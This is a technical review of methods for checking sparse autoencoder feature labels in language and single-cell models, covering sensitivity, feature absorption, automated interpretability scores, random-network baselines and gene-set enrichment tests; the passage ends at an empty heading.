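Tian and colleagues examined an SAE with about a million features from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. Most of the features they could test scored well. However, 1,347 features had an automated explanation score of at least 0.9, which means that a language model given only the label could predict very well which texts activate the feature, and some of these had low sensitivity. Sensitivity was 50% or less for 82 of them, 20% or less for 23, and zero for 8. The 82 are only 6% of the group, though Tian and colleagues describe them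 as many interpretable features with poor sensitivity. Three of the eight features may have scored zero because the generated texts put the important words at the very start, where the feature had no context.

The low scores are probably mostly real. Annotators who didn't know which texts were generated compared 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a feature with the feature's actual examples. They judged 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the examples, versus 83% of the 24 texts that did activate it.

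Average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew, from 92–94% with 65,000 features to 85–87% with a million. The trend remained when the researchers controlled for how often features fire. They also report the trend for smaller SAEs of seven designs, with up to 65,000 features, on two models. An appendix table lists average sensitivities of about 98% for these smaller SAEs at every size after filtering, which would make the trend there tiny. These figures may instead be the share of shortened examples that still activate a feature, so the results for the larger SAEs are better evidence.

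These averages leave out most features. Tian and colleagues dropped any feature that fired in fewer than 15 passages, and any that stopped firing on more than 10% of its examples when the examples were shortened. These filters removed 79% of the features in the million-feature SAEs and 51% in the 65,000-feature SAEs. Rare features and features that depend on long contexts are therefore largely missing.

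The method also measures something narrower than a label's sensitivity. If all 15 examples for a feature labelled "past-tense verbs" contain "was", GPT-4.1-mini should write ten more sentences with "was", and the feature could score 100% while missing "walked" and every other past-tense verb. This is probably why these scores are so much higher than those of Turner and colleagues, who started from the label. A high score shows that the feature is reliable on texts like its examples, but not that the label describes those texts narrowly enough.

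### Feature absorption

Some misses result from how SAEs are trained. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied these misses in *A is for Absorption* using an unambiguous concept, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few words with their first letters and asked for the first letter of another word. They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the first letter from the model's activations, and looked for the SAE feature most similar to the probe for each letter.

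Feature 6510 in an SAE for layer 3 looks like a good "starts with S" feature. Its F1 score, which combines specificity and sensitivity and has a maximum of 1, is 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short", although the probe detects the S and the model can spell the word. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

Feature 1085, the feature for "short", had absorbed the information that the word starts with S. Its direction contains a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as that of feature 6510, but on "short" the feature fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about the same amount of "starts with S" to the model's activations. When Chanin and colleagues ablated feature 1085, the model's preference for the correct letter fell far more than when they ablated any other feature. When they first removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, ablation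 no longer had a significant effect.

The sparsity penalty rewards this. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" by a direction $s$ and "short" by a direction $w$, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The activations for the word are then $s + w$, and an SAE can rebuild them in two ways:

$$s + w = 1 \cdot s + 1 \cdot w \qquad \text{or} \qquad s + w = \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{s + w}{\sqrt{2}}$$

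The version on the left uses two features with a total activation of 2. The one on the right uses a single feature with an activation of about 1.41. Both reconstruct the word perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty, so training favours it. The "starts with S" feature then must not activate on "short", which it can achieve by subtracting $w$ from its encoder direction. Chanin and colleagues prove the same result for an SAE whose directions can have any length, where the total falls from 2 to 1.

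They also trained a tiny SAE on artificial data with four known directions. When the directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one occurred only with another, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S", absorption appeared.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested on real language models. It was more common in SAEs with more features and in those with fewer features active at once. Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity in the same two cases, so absorption may explain part of their result, although they didn't test this. The measured absorption rates are probably too low, because the measure counts a case only if the main feature doesn't activate at all and a single other feature clearly takes its place. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where the model has already copied the information about the letter to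 another position in the text.

Someone who reads only one page of a dashboard can't detect absorption. The examples for feature 6510 don't include "short", but they also leave out most other words that start with S. Every example for feature 1085 contains "short", so a reader would not think to add "starts with S" to the label.

### Do weak activations matter?

The Golden Gate Bridge feature fires most strongly on references to the bridge, and more weakly on things such as other bridges, monuments and San Francisco attractions. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 firings for each of their four features, and it rated the texts with strong firings as highly consistent with the labels.

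*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, examines the rest of the graph and compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid". By a rough visual estimate, fewer than 10% of the feature's firings are strong enough for the label to fit, and at the median firing the text has nothing to do with the bridge.

Even for a fairly good feature, most weak firings are likely to be incorrect, because most text isn't about the concept. Suppose a concept appears on 1,000 of a million tokens and a feature fires on all of them. If the feature also fires weakly on just 0.5% of the other 999,000 tokens, that adds 4,995 firings, and specificity falls to 17%. Some weak firings may also reflect a real but looser connection, as when a feature for one San Francisco bridge fires on another.

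Some weak activations fit the feature's label perfectly. In a variant of their artificial experiment, Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the general direction vary. The feature for that direction had an activation of 1.00 when the direction occurred alone, but only 0.22 when the more specific direction was also present. They call this partial absorption. A researcher who discarded all weak activations as noise would lose such cases and lower the feature's sensitivity further.

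The main argument for giving weak firings less weight is that they affect the model less, as Bricken and colleagues argued for their Arabic-script feature. In a comment on the post, one of the post writer's co-authors agreed that nobody should interpret a feature by its strongest example alone, but proposed measuring the share of the feature's total activation that falls on bridge texts. An evaluation on Anthropic's research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, also weights examples in proportion to their activation.

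Weighting firings by strength can make a large difference. If a feature fires 100 times on the bridge with strength 10 and 900 times on other things with strength 1, the label fits 10% of the firings but 53% of the total activation. The remaining 47% is still a large share to leave unexplained. The same commenter pointed out that removing weak activations worsens a model's predictions, though less than removing strong ones does. Later layers may use the weak activations for something the label doesn't mention.

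How much a feature's weak activations matter depends on what the label is for. They matter little to someone who steers a model by holding the feature at ten times its maximum, but a lot to someone who wants to shut down a system whenever a "code error" feature fires, because most alarms could be false. A higher threshold would prevent many false alarms but miss some real errors. For this second use, a label should include an activation threshold, as in "Golden Gate Bridge, above half of the maximum activation," so that people can test it. It should also come with the feature's specificity and sensitivity above that threshold.

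### Choosing better examples

The easiest remedy is to draw examples from the feature's whole activation range, as Bricken and colleagues did. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests printing the share of all firings next to each interval, so that readers can see how rare the strong ones are. Sampling at random from all firings is even simpler. If the label fits 80 of 100 firings sampled this way, its specificity on the kind of text sampled is probably between 71% and 87%.

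Examples sampled across the full range of activations can still mislead if they come from an unusual source of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences from each of four sources into five groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Within a single source, 23% to 30% of the combinations of neuron and word showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed it in all four sources. So fewer than one in ten of the trends in any one source held in all the others, even though every trend covered the full range of activations. The 1.9% is still far more than chance would produce in four sources at once, which suggests that some directions in BERT do have a general meaning.

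Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. For a dashboard, this would mean separate lists of top examples from novels, encyclopedias, forum posts and code. One large mixed collection is not a substitute, because the kind of text that activates the feature most strongly can fill the whole list.

When several labels fit the same examples, it helps to test near-miss negatives, which are texts that resemble the examples but lack the labelled concept. For neuron 221, "What is the meaning of life?" keeps the form of the question but drops the song, while "She played 'Angel' by Eric Clapton" does the reverse. Random text is a much weaker test. A feature that fires on bridges in general would rarely fire on random text, so it would pass as a Golden Gate Bridge feature. But near misses can't reveal where a feature fails to fire on its concept, and somebody has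 to think of them. Turner and colleagues warn that tests based on invented examples may have blind spots that are hard to predict.

Live testing can reveal occurrences that a feature misses if the user tries enough examples. If a "starts with S" feature misses 5% of S words, the chance that it fires on all of 20 randomly chosen ones is 36%. It takes about 60 words to bring this below 5%. For first letters, a researcher can go through the whole vocabulary. For the Golden Gate Bridge, the critical post proposes searching a large collection of text for the exact phrase and plotting the feature's activation each time it appears. This test takes little effort, and a failure would be hard to explain away. Concepts like brain sciences have no such phrase, so the best option is to have a language model filter ordinary text, although it must read a great deal of text for every concept.

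### Enrichment at the top of an activation ranking

The researcher fixes the set for an enrichment test beforehand, so an annotator's eagerness to see patterns can't affect the result. But if the test uses only the top of an activation ranking, like Kendiukhov's test of each feature's top 20 genes, it shares most of the other faults of top-activating examples. It ignores weak firings and can't show which members of the set the feature doesn't fire on. The ranking can also change with the data run through the model. Rankings by logit weights don't have this last problem, because they need no data.

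Suppose a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens contains 2,500 past-tense verbs, and a feature fires on 20 of them and on no other token. The feature's top 20 tokens are then all past-tense verbs. The chance of this in a random draw of 20 tokens is about $10^{-26}$, yet the feature misses 99.2% of the past-tense verbs.

A running sum over the whole ranking would give the opposite impression. The other 49,980 tokens all have an activation of zero, so their order is arbitrary. If the remaining verbs are spread evenly among them, the sum peaks at 20/2,500, or 0.008, and the p-value is about 0.7. Reporting both shares, 20 out of 20 and 20 out of 2,500, would show the perfect specificity that the running sum misses and the poor sensitivity that the top-20 test misses.

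## Random networks whose features look interpretable

Tian and colleagues found features that had automated explanation scores of at least 0.9 but fired on few or none of the texts written to resemble the features' examples. Two research groups found another weakness in these scores when they computed them for networks and SAEs with random weights. Many of the resulting features scored about as well as features from fully trained networks and SAEs.

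### How language models score labels

Nobody can read the dashboards of millions of features, so researchers have language models write the labels and check them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a procedure that other groups have since adopted:

1. Run 10 million tokens of text through the model and the SAE, and record where each feature fires.
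2. Show an explainer model 40 passages of 32 tokens on which a feature fires, with the activating tokens marked, and ask for a short label.
3. Give the label to a judge, which is also a language model, together with new passages, only some of which activate the feature.
4. Report how well the judge tells the two groups apart.

The judge can do one of two tasks. In detection, it reads whole passages and predicts which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, every passage has some marked tokens, and the judge predicts which passages have the marks on the tokens that activate the feature. A label can score well on one task and badly on the other. Suppose a feature fires on commas in recipes, and its label is just "commas". The judge would do well at fuzzing, because the correctly marked tokens are all commas, but badly at detection, because nearly every passage contains a comma.

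Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of 81 labels. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection. They also found that labels written from only the strongest examples were concise and good at ruling out passages that don't activate the feature, but often failed on weak activations. Labels written from examples across the whole range of activation strengths were sometimes too broad to mean much.

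A label that is far too broad can still score well, because activating passages are much more common in the test than in ordinary text. Suppose half of the test passages activate the feature, and the judge accepts 90% of these and 5% of the others as fitting the label. The judge's accuracy is then 92.5%. If the feature fires on only one in 1,000 ordinary passages, then out of a million the judge would accept 900 that activate the feature and 49,950 that don't. The feature would therefore fire on fewer than 2% of the passages that fit its label.

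The mix of passages also affects what counts as a good score. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with eight measures of SAE quality, uses 14 passages per feature, ten of which are random. A judge that rejected every passage would be right about 71% of the time, so an accuracy of 75% is poor on this test. It would be respectable if half the passages were random.

### Pythia models with random weights

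If a label's score shows that a network has learned a concept, features from a network that has learned nothing should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models, using sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on four altered versions:

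- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers, which had the same mean and variance as the trained weights they replaced
- a model with random weights everywhere except in the embeddings and the unembedding
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a noise control, which kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise, so that even two occurrences of "the" had nothing in common.

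For each SAE, they drew 100 features at random, had Llama 3.1 70B write and judge the labels, and computed a fuzzing score. The score is the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked passage above a wrongly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the larger models, the features of the random networks scored about as well as those of the trained network, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models such as Pythia-70M. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, whose automated scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. The size of the SAEs may explain the difference. Heap and colleagues gave each SAE 64 times as many features as the model has numbers per token, which is about 33,000 features for the smallest model and 262,000 for the largest. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens,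 so only the larger SAEs had enough features for every token to have its own.

Most of the random networks' features seem to be of this kind. One feature from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model fires on "trainers", whether the word refers to tennis coaches, running shoes or training equipment. Another, from a network with random weights, fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Either feature would look consistent on a dashboard.

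A high fuzzing score doesn't guarantee a correct label. One feature in the trained model is labeled 'Prefixes or words starting with "Re" often indicating repetition, return, or renewal' and scores 0.961. All five examples that Heap and colleagues print for it are names beginning with "Kre", such as Kreep and Kreiger. The judge probably did well because a marked "Kre" looks more like "Re" than a randomly marked token does.

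The scores are also insensitive to how well the SAE reconstructs the model's activations. On Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues trained some SAEs with very few features, only four of which could be active at once. Their reconstructions were clearly worse, but their features had similar automated scores.

### One token or many

Heap and colleagues expected the trained networks to have more abstract features, so they also measured how many different tokens each feature responds to. They took a feature's strongest examples and computed the share $p_t$ of its total activation that fell on each token $t$. The entropy of these shares is

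$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A feature that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of zero, and one whose activation is spread equally over eight tokens has an entropy of log 8.

This measure did distinguish the trained networks from the random ones. In the trained networks, average entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent concepts that many different words can express. In the random networks, it was generally lower and did not rise this way.

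High entropy alone isn't a sign of abstraction, because the noise control had high entropy in every layer. Its features fired on unrelated tokens, and their labels could not be used to predict where. Only the trained network had features with both high entropy and a high fuzzing score. In the random networks, features that fired on many tokens tended to have low scores. One feature in layer 16 of the trained network fires on house numbers in European addresses, such as "Seepromenade 5" and "Hallenbadweg 4". Its fuzzing score is 0.957, although its label mentions only numbers used as identifiers or counters.

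Entropy is more informative about a whole SAE than about a single feature. A layer-4 feature of the trained model fires on the word "black" and has very low entropy. A feature for the same word in a random network would also have very low entropy, so the layer-4 feature's examples don't show whether training played any part in it.

### Scores without a written label

Automated scores also depend on how good the explainer is, so a weak explainer can hide a difference between two networks. In layer 28 of the trained model, one feature's five examples are all about the company Procter & Gamble. Llama described them as "Short sequences of characters that appear to be fragments of words", and this bad label gave a clear feature a score of only 0.713.

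Paulo and Belrose (ICLR 2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, avoid this problem by leaving out the label. In their main test, intruder detection, the judge sees five short passages. Four activate the feature, and the fifth, the intruder, activates only other features. The activating tokens are marked, and a similar number of random tokens are marked in the intruder. The judge has to pick the intruder, so guessing is right 20% of the time.

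Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 features of SmolLM2, a small language model, and picked the intruder 64% of the time. When the examples came from the strongest tenth of a feature's activations, they were right 78% of the time. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. The scores of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same task had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores. This is higher than the correlations for fuzzing and detection, though in those comparisons the people and the language models did different tasks.

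In a variation, all five passages activated the feature, but one did so at a different strength. Llama 3.1 70B found a passage from the weakest tenth among four from the strongest tenth 51% of the time, but it did worse than chance at finding a strong passage among four weak ones. This suggests that strong examples have something in common that weak ones lack, because the two tasks should be about equally hard if a feature has one meaning at different intensities.

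Paulo and Belrose's second method, example embedding, is faster because it needs only a small model that turns passages into vectors. A feature scores high if the passages that activate it are more similar to each other than to other passages. Standard models did badly at this, so the researchers trained one for the task.

Neither method is likely to distinguish trained networks from random ones, which fuzzing also failed to do. If four passages have "trainers" marked and a fifth has a random word marked, the fifth is easy to pick out whether or not the network has learned anything. Random networks could even score higher than they did with fuzzing, because a badly worded label would no longer lower the scores of their single-token features.

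### SAEs with random parts

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model and trained the SAE normally. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead used a trained model, Gemma-2-2B, and prevented parts of the SAE from learning. One version had a frozen decoder, so the features' directions stayed random. Another had a frozen encoder, so each feature responded to a random combination of the model's activations, although the SAE could still learn the threshold for firing. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move, but their cosine similarity with their random starting directions had to stay at 0.8 or above.

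Korznikov and colleagues report automated interpretability scores of 0.87 for their baselines and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The judge received 50 activating and 50 non-activating passages per feature, so guessing would give 0.5. They also used two measures from SAEBench, sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing picks the single feature that best separates two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how well it classifies them. Causal editing copies feature activations from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and checks whether the model's answers then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The table shows the results for one SAE design.

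| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The paper's summary compares the trained SAE with the best baseline on each measure (the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for editing), but no single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. Across three layers from two models, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and were significantly better in 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

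The baselines' sparse probing scores also seem less impressive when compared with a simpler method. Karvonen and colleagues got 0.65 in the same layer of Gemma-2-2B by using the model's own activations without any SAE, which is slightly above the frozen encoder's 0.638.

The comparison of 0.87 with 0.90 is weaker evidence against automated scores than it seems, because the automated score depends only on when a feature fires. That depends on the encoder, which was trained without restriction in both versions with a restricted decoder. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. They computed the automated scores from a single training run, but this gap is too large for that to explain. It is still notable that any random combinations of a trained model's activations fire in ways that can be described, though Bolukbasi and colleagues had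 already found a similar result for random directions in BERT.

The soft-frozen decoder isn't very random either. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with some other direction, because $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$. Gemma-2-2B represents a token with 2,304 numbers, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or 0.02. A soft-frozen feature's cosine with a meaningful direction could therefore be about 29 times what is typical by chance. A cosine of 0.8 allows a turn of 37 degrees, though Korznikov and colleagues call the adjustments "vanishingly small". A stricter limit of 0.95 still allows a cosine of 0.31 with another direction, and it lowered the sparse probing score only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the causal editing score from 0.728 to 0.681.

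Their experiment with artificial data is stronger evidence that an SAE can do well on explained variance, a standard measure, and still miss most of what it should find. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each data point from about 20 of them. The SAEs had the right number of features and sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, as concepts are in text, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all from among the most common, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

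Both numbers can be true because, with the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 7–9% of directions account for 50–59% of all occurrences. An SAE that learns only these can reconstruct much of the data, and its remaining features can reduce the error further without matching any true direction. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was solvable. The other three designs recovered almost none but still explained about 67% of the variance.

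### A correct label for an untrained network

One can reply to Heap and colleagues that their random networks contain real structure, and that the SAEs were right to find it. They raise this possibility themselves. Suppose that the input to a layer is a sum of a few directions out of many, plus some noise:

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon$$

Here the columns of $D$ are the directions, and $z$ contains their strengths, most of which are zero. If a layer multiplies this by a matrix $W$, the result is

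$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The layer changes the directions but not the strengths $z$, so an SAE could find the same features after the layer as before it, even if $W$ is random.

Real layers do more than multiply matrices, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network that also replaces negative numbers with zero. SAEs needed fewer active features to describe its output than its input, even when the input was noise with no sparse structure. Random networks may therefore create some sparsity as well as preserve it, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in their Pythia experiments. The noise control kept all the trained layers but removed consistent embeddings, and its labels predicted almost nothing, which suggests that the input is essential for readable labels.

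The reply is convincing as a defence of SAEs. If a feature in a random network fires on "trainers" and nothing else, the label "the word 'trainers'" is correct, and its specificity and sensitivity could both be perfect. But the network learned nothing about trainers. It received a distinct vector for the token and passed on a version of it, and the SAE, which did learn from text, assigned a feature to that vector. The label correctly describes when the feature fires, but it doesn't show what the network learned or whether the network uses the feature.

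A perfect score for "the word 'trainers'" in a trained model is no evidence of learning, because an untrained model would probably yield the same feature. The house-number feature is better evidence, because the network must combine information from several tokens to fire on many different numbers in a particular kind of context. A comparison with a random network can show how much of a score is possible without training.

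Features from random networks may be especially likely to look interpretable in language, since a rare word often stands for a specific concept. Heap and colleagues contrast language with chess, where Karvonen and others had found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained model than from a random one. A useful chess concept such as a knight fork doesn't correspond to any single move in the input, so the network has to compute it.

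Untrained features may be less likely to pass tests of their effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues amplified features of Gemma 2 9B while it generated text, then measured how much that text raised the probability a language model assigned to the feature's label. Features from a trained SAE scored clearly higher than features from a randomly initialised one, and higher than real features with randomly assigned labels. Some features with low fuzzing scores did well on this test. One made Gemma write words about reputation, but the texts that activate it had no simple description. Gemma was trained in all of these comparisons, so they show that the SAE's training matters but don't show that a random network would fail.

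### Would an enrichment test do better?

We can partly infer how an enrichment test would behave on a random network from how the test works. The arguments below are based on reasoning, not experimental results.

One kind of enrichment test ranks tokens by how strongly they activate a feature. In a network with random embeddings, "walked" and "jumped" have unrelated vectors, so a feature that fires on one is no more likely to fire on the other. Its top 20 tokens would normally include at most one or two past-tense verbs, about as many as a random draw. The test would therefore find no enrichment, while an automated explanation score for the same feature could be close to perfect. Enrichment does better here because it requires the feature to respond similarly to different tokens in the same category.

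An enrichment test could still mislead when the words in a set tend to occur together. Even with random weights, attention mixes the vectors of earlier tokens into the current one, so the activations contain traces of the surrounding text. A feature might respond to traces of a few common medical words and therefore fire on "patient", "dose" and "tumour". The set of medical terms would then be enriched, although the grouping comes from the text and not from anything the network learned. Past-tense verbs are a safer set, since they appear in all kinds of text.

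Shuffling the tokens wouldn't reveal this error, but running the same test on a randomised copy of the model would. If 6% of the trained model's features and 4% of the random model's features passed a threshold for medical terms, most of the result would not depend on training. If only 0.1% of the random model's features passed, nearly all of the result would depend on training.

A fully random network is too weak a baseline for enrichment tests on logit weights. Its unembedding columns are unrelated even for related words, so token sets would be enriched only about as often as chance predicts. Enrichment above that level would show that training had organised the vocabulary, but not that the feature means anything. Random directions in the trained model remain the stricter comparison.

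GPT-2 uses the same embeddings for input and output, so feature 18206 may promote girls' names merely because it recognises them, which could happen even if the layers were random. Random directions can't test this. A researcher could instead keep GPT-2's trained embeddings, randomise its layers, train a new SAE at the same point and score its features on the same list of names. If some of them scored as high as feature 18206, that feature's enrichment score would be no evidence that the model had learned to predict girls' names.

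## Pathway labels for features of single-cell models

Bloom and Lin had to make their own token sets, but biologists have been compiling gene sets for decades. Gene Ontology lists the genes known to take part in each of thousands of biological processes, and KEGG and Reactome do the same for pathways. STRING records which proteins interact, and TRRUST records the target genes of each transcription factor, a protein that switches genes on or off.

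Enrichment tests are also needed more for single-cell models than for language models. Anyone who reads English can form a hypothesis from promoted tokens such as "Mr" and "businessman", but few people can interpret a list of genes this way. For example, the genes that most activate one feature of Geneformer, a model of human cells, include RRM1, E2F1, MCM4, MCM6 and RAD51. An enrichment test identifies them as genes for DNA replication and repair.

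### From 20 genes to a label

Geneformer and scGPT were each trained on the gene expression of about 30 million single cells, meaning how much RNA each cell makes from each gene. Geneformer receives a cell's genes as tokens in order of expression, while scGPT receives the genes along with their expression values. Kendiukhov trained a TopK SAE on each layer of both models, with 32 features active at each gene.

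A feature counted as annotated if its top 20 genes were enriched for at least one gene set from the five databases at a false discovery rate below 5%.

| | Geneformer | scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 18 | 12 |
| Cells run through the model | 2,000 from the leukaemia cell line K562 | 3,000 from immune tissue, kidney and lung |
| Features per layer | 4,608 | 2,048 |
| Features that ever fire | 82,525 | 24,527 |
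| Annotated features | 43,241 (52.4%) | 7,595 (31.0%) |

Kendiukhov suggests that Geneformer's rate is higher because scGPT's continuous expression values spread information more evenly over its features. But the two SAEs were also given different cells, and either difference could explain the gap, so the higher rate doesn't show that Geneformer has learned more biology. Comparing layers of one model is safer. In Geneformer, 58.6% of features were annotated in the first layer, 45.4% in layer 8, about 56% in layers 10 and 11, and 47.0% in the last. Kendiukhov takes the dip in the middle as a sign of more abstract computation. That is possible, but features that depend more on the whole cell than on the individual gene would also have less coherent gene lists.

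Some labels seem to fit their features very well. For example, one first-layer feature fires most on CDK1, CDC20, DLGAP5 and PBK, which are all active when a cell is about to divide. Other labels need more care, such as "B cell activation" for a feature whose top genes include ARL6IP4, SQSTM1 and JAK1. The data came from K562 cells, which derive from a myeloid leukaemia and aren't B cells, so the feature can't have been detecting activated B cells. Such a label can arise because databases list a gene under every process it is known to contribute to, in any type of cell, and many genes contribute to several.

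### Fisher's exact test and the choice of background

Kendiukhov used Fisher's exact test in its one-sided form. It gives the probability that a random draw of genes would contain at least as many members of the set as the feature's list does. If the draw comes from a background of $N$ genes, $K$ of which belong to the set, and the list has $n$ genes with $k$ hits, then

$$p = \sum_{i=k}^{\min(n,K)} \frac{\binom{K}{i}\binom{N-K}{n-i}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

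Each term is the hypergeometric probability of exactly $i$ hits, which is the number of ways to pick $i$ members and $n-i$ other genes, divided by the number of ways to pick any $n$ genes.

The researcher has to choose $N$, and the choice can decide the result. Suppose three of a feature's 20 top genes belong to a pathway. If the background has 10,000 genes and 100 are in the pathway, a random list of 20 would contain 0.2 pathway genes on average, and the p-value is about 0.001. But if the cells in the experiment express only 2,000 genes, no other gene could have made the list. If the pathway serves a basic function such as protein production, which is active in nearly every cell, as many as 80 of its 100 genes might be among those 2,000. A random list would then contain 0.8 pathway genes on average, and the p-value would be about 0.04.

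The error adds up over many features. About 4.3% of random lists drawn from the smaller background would contain at least three genes from this pathway. In a layer with 4,608 features, that is about 200 lists, and a researcher who used the larger background would give every one of them a p-value of 0.001 or less. As with shuffled tokens, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can't correct for this.

Kendiukhov's paper specifies the test, the correction and the length of the list, but not the background gene set. A K562 cell contributed 2,028 genes on average, and scGPT takes at most 1,200 per cell, starting with the most strongly expressed. Different cells express different genes, so more genes than these per-cell counts could have appeared in some list, but probably far fewer than the roughly 20,000 human protein-coding genes. If the background was the whole genome, the 52.4% and 31.0% figures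 are too high by an unknown amount. This objection does not apply if the background included only the genes that the models received.

In an earlier study of bone marrow cells, *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of latent representations?*, Schuster (2024) explicitly used the 13,431 genes measured in those cells as the background and tested only Gene Ontology terms that contained 20 to 500 of them. For each feature, Schuster compared the cells that activated it most with cells that didn't activate it, and looked for terms enriched among the genes whose expression differed. He found at least one term for 81.76% of the active features. Schuster (2025) calls the procedure scFeatureLens in a later version, *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*

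The 81.76% figure has a different weakness. Schuster kept every term with a p-value below 0.05 in both of two tests, without requiring a low false discovery rate. The results contain 1,461 different terms, so the procedure must have tested at least that many per feature. If the two tests were independent, a term with no real enrichment would pass both with a probability of 0.0025, and we would expect at least three or four false terms per feature. The number could be higher, because the tests use the same data and so are not independent. But small counts make such tests conservative, and almost a fifth of the features got no term, so it could also be lower. In either case, the 81.76% can't serve as an estimate of how many features have a biological meaning.

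### Ablation and gene knockdown

To test whether Geneformer uses these features, Kendiukhov ablated 50 richly annotated ones in layer 11, one at a time, in 200 cells each. For each feature, Kendiukhov divided the average change in the model's output at genes in the annotated set by the average change at all other genes, ignoring the signs of the two averages. This specificity ratio had a median of 2.36 and was above 2 for 30 features and above 10 for six. The highest ratio was 114.5, for a feature labelled as negative regulation of cell differentiation.

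These results show that Geneformer's output depends on the features, but they are weaker evidence for the labels. A feature got its label because it fires strongly on some genes in the set. Removing it changes the model's activations most where it fires, so one would expect a ratio above 1 even if the label were a poor summary. A stricter test would compare genes in the set with other genes on which the feature fires equally strongly.

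The very high ratios are also fragile. Kendiukhov averaged the changes before taking the absolute value, so changes of +0.2 at one gene and −0.2 at another cancel out. For the feature with the highest ratio, the average change was −0.208 at genes in the set and +0.002 at the others. The denominator may be so small because the other genes barely changed, or because their increases and decreases cancelled out.

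Two of the ten most specific features share a label that refers to the microtubules that separate chromosomes when a cell divides. Ablating one lowered the outputs for genes in the set by 2.799 on average, and ablating the other raised them by 0.672. Nobody could have predicted these opposite effects from the label alone.

In scGPT, the same experiment gave a median ratio of 0.98, and none of the 50 features exceeded 2. Kendiukhov had not saved the original expression values and had to set every gene's expression to 1, which probably weakened the effect. The scGPT result is therefore uninformative rather than negative, which leaves ablation evidence from only 50 features in one layer of one model.

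A harder test used real cells in which biologists had reduced the activity of a single gene with CRISPR interference. Kendiukhov took 100 such knockdowns, 48 of them of transcription factors with known targets in TRRUST. If the model had learned which genes a transcription factor controls, knocking it down should change features whose top genes are among the factor's targets. In layer 11, 92 of the knockdowns changed at least one feature, but only 3 of the 48 transcription factor knockdowns (6.2%) produced a response specific to the factor's targets, below the 30% Kendiukhov had set as the criterion for success.

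To test whether the narrow range of cells caused the poor result, Kendiukhov trained new SAEs on a mixture of K562 cells and cells from other tissues. With these SAEs, five of the 48 factors passed. None of the five was among the three that had passed before, so most of these few successes may well be due to chance. Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer and that the model has learned which genes tend to be active together, but very little about which gene controls which.

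The evidence for this conclusion is suggestive but not strong. Each knockdown had only 20 cells, and on average only 2.54 features responded, which left about 50 top genes to search for a factor's targets. TRRUST also lists only a fraction of the true targets, as Kendiukhov acknowledges. The result is still a clear reason for caution about labels. Layer 11 has 112 enrichments for transcription factor targets, but the knockdowns give little reason to think that those features track the factors themselves.

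### What the atlases add

Kendiukhov published the features of both models, more than 107,000 in all, on two websites. Like Neuronpedia, each site has a page for every feature. Users can also browse by layer, follow connections between layers, or view groups of features that tend to fire together.

The two search functions are the most useful for checking labels. A search by gene finds features whatever their labels, including unlabeled ones. A search by Gene Ontology or pathway term shows how many features share a label, and so how little the label distinguishes them. Each feature's page shows the genes behind its label, and a biologist might notice that they are better known for other roles, as with "B cell activation". Both sites serve stored results, so users can't run their own cells through the model as Neuronpedia users can with their own sentences.

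### Ranking all the genes

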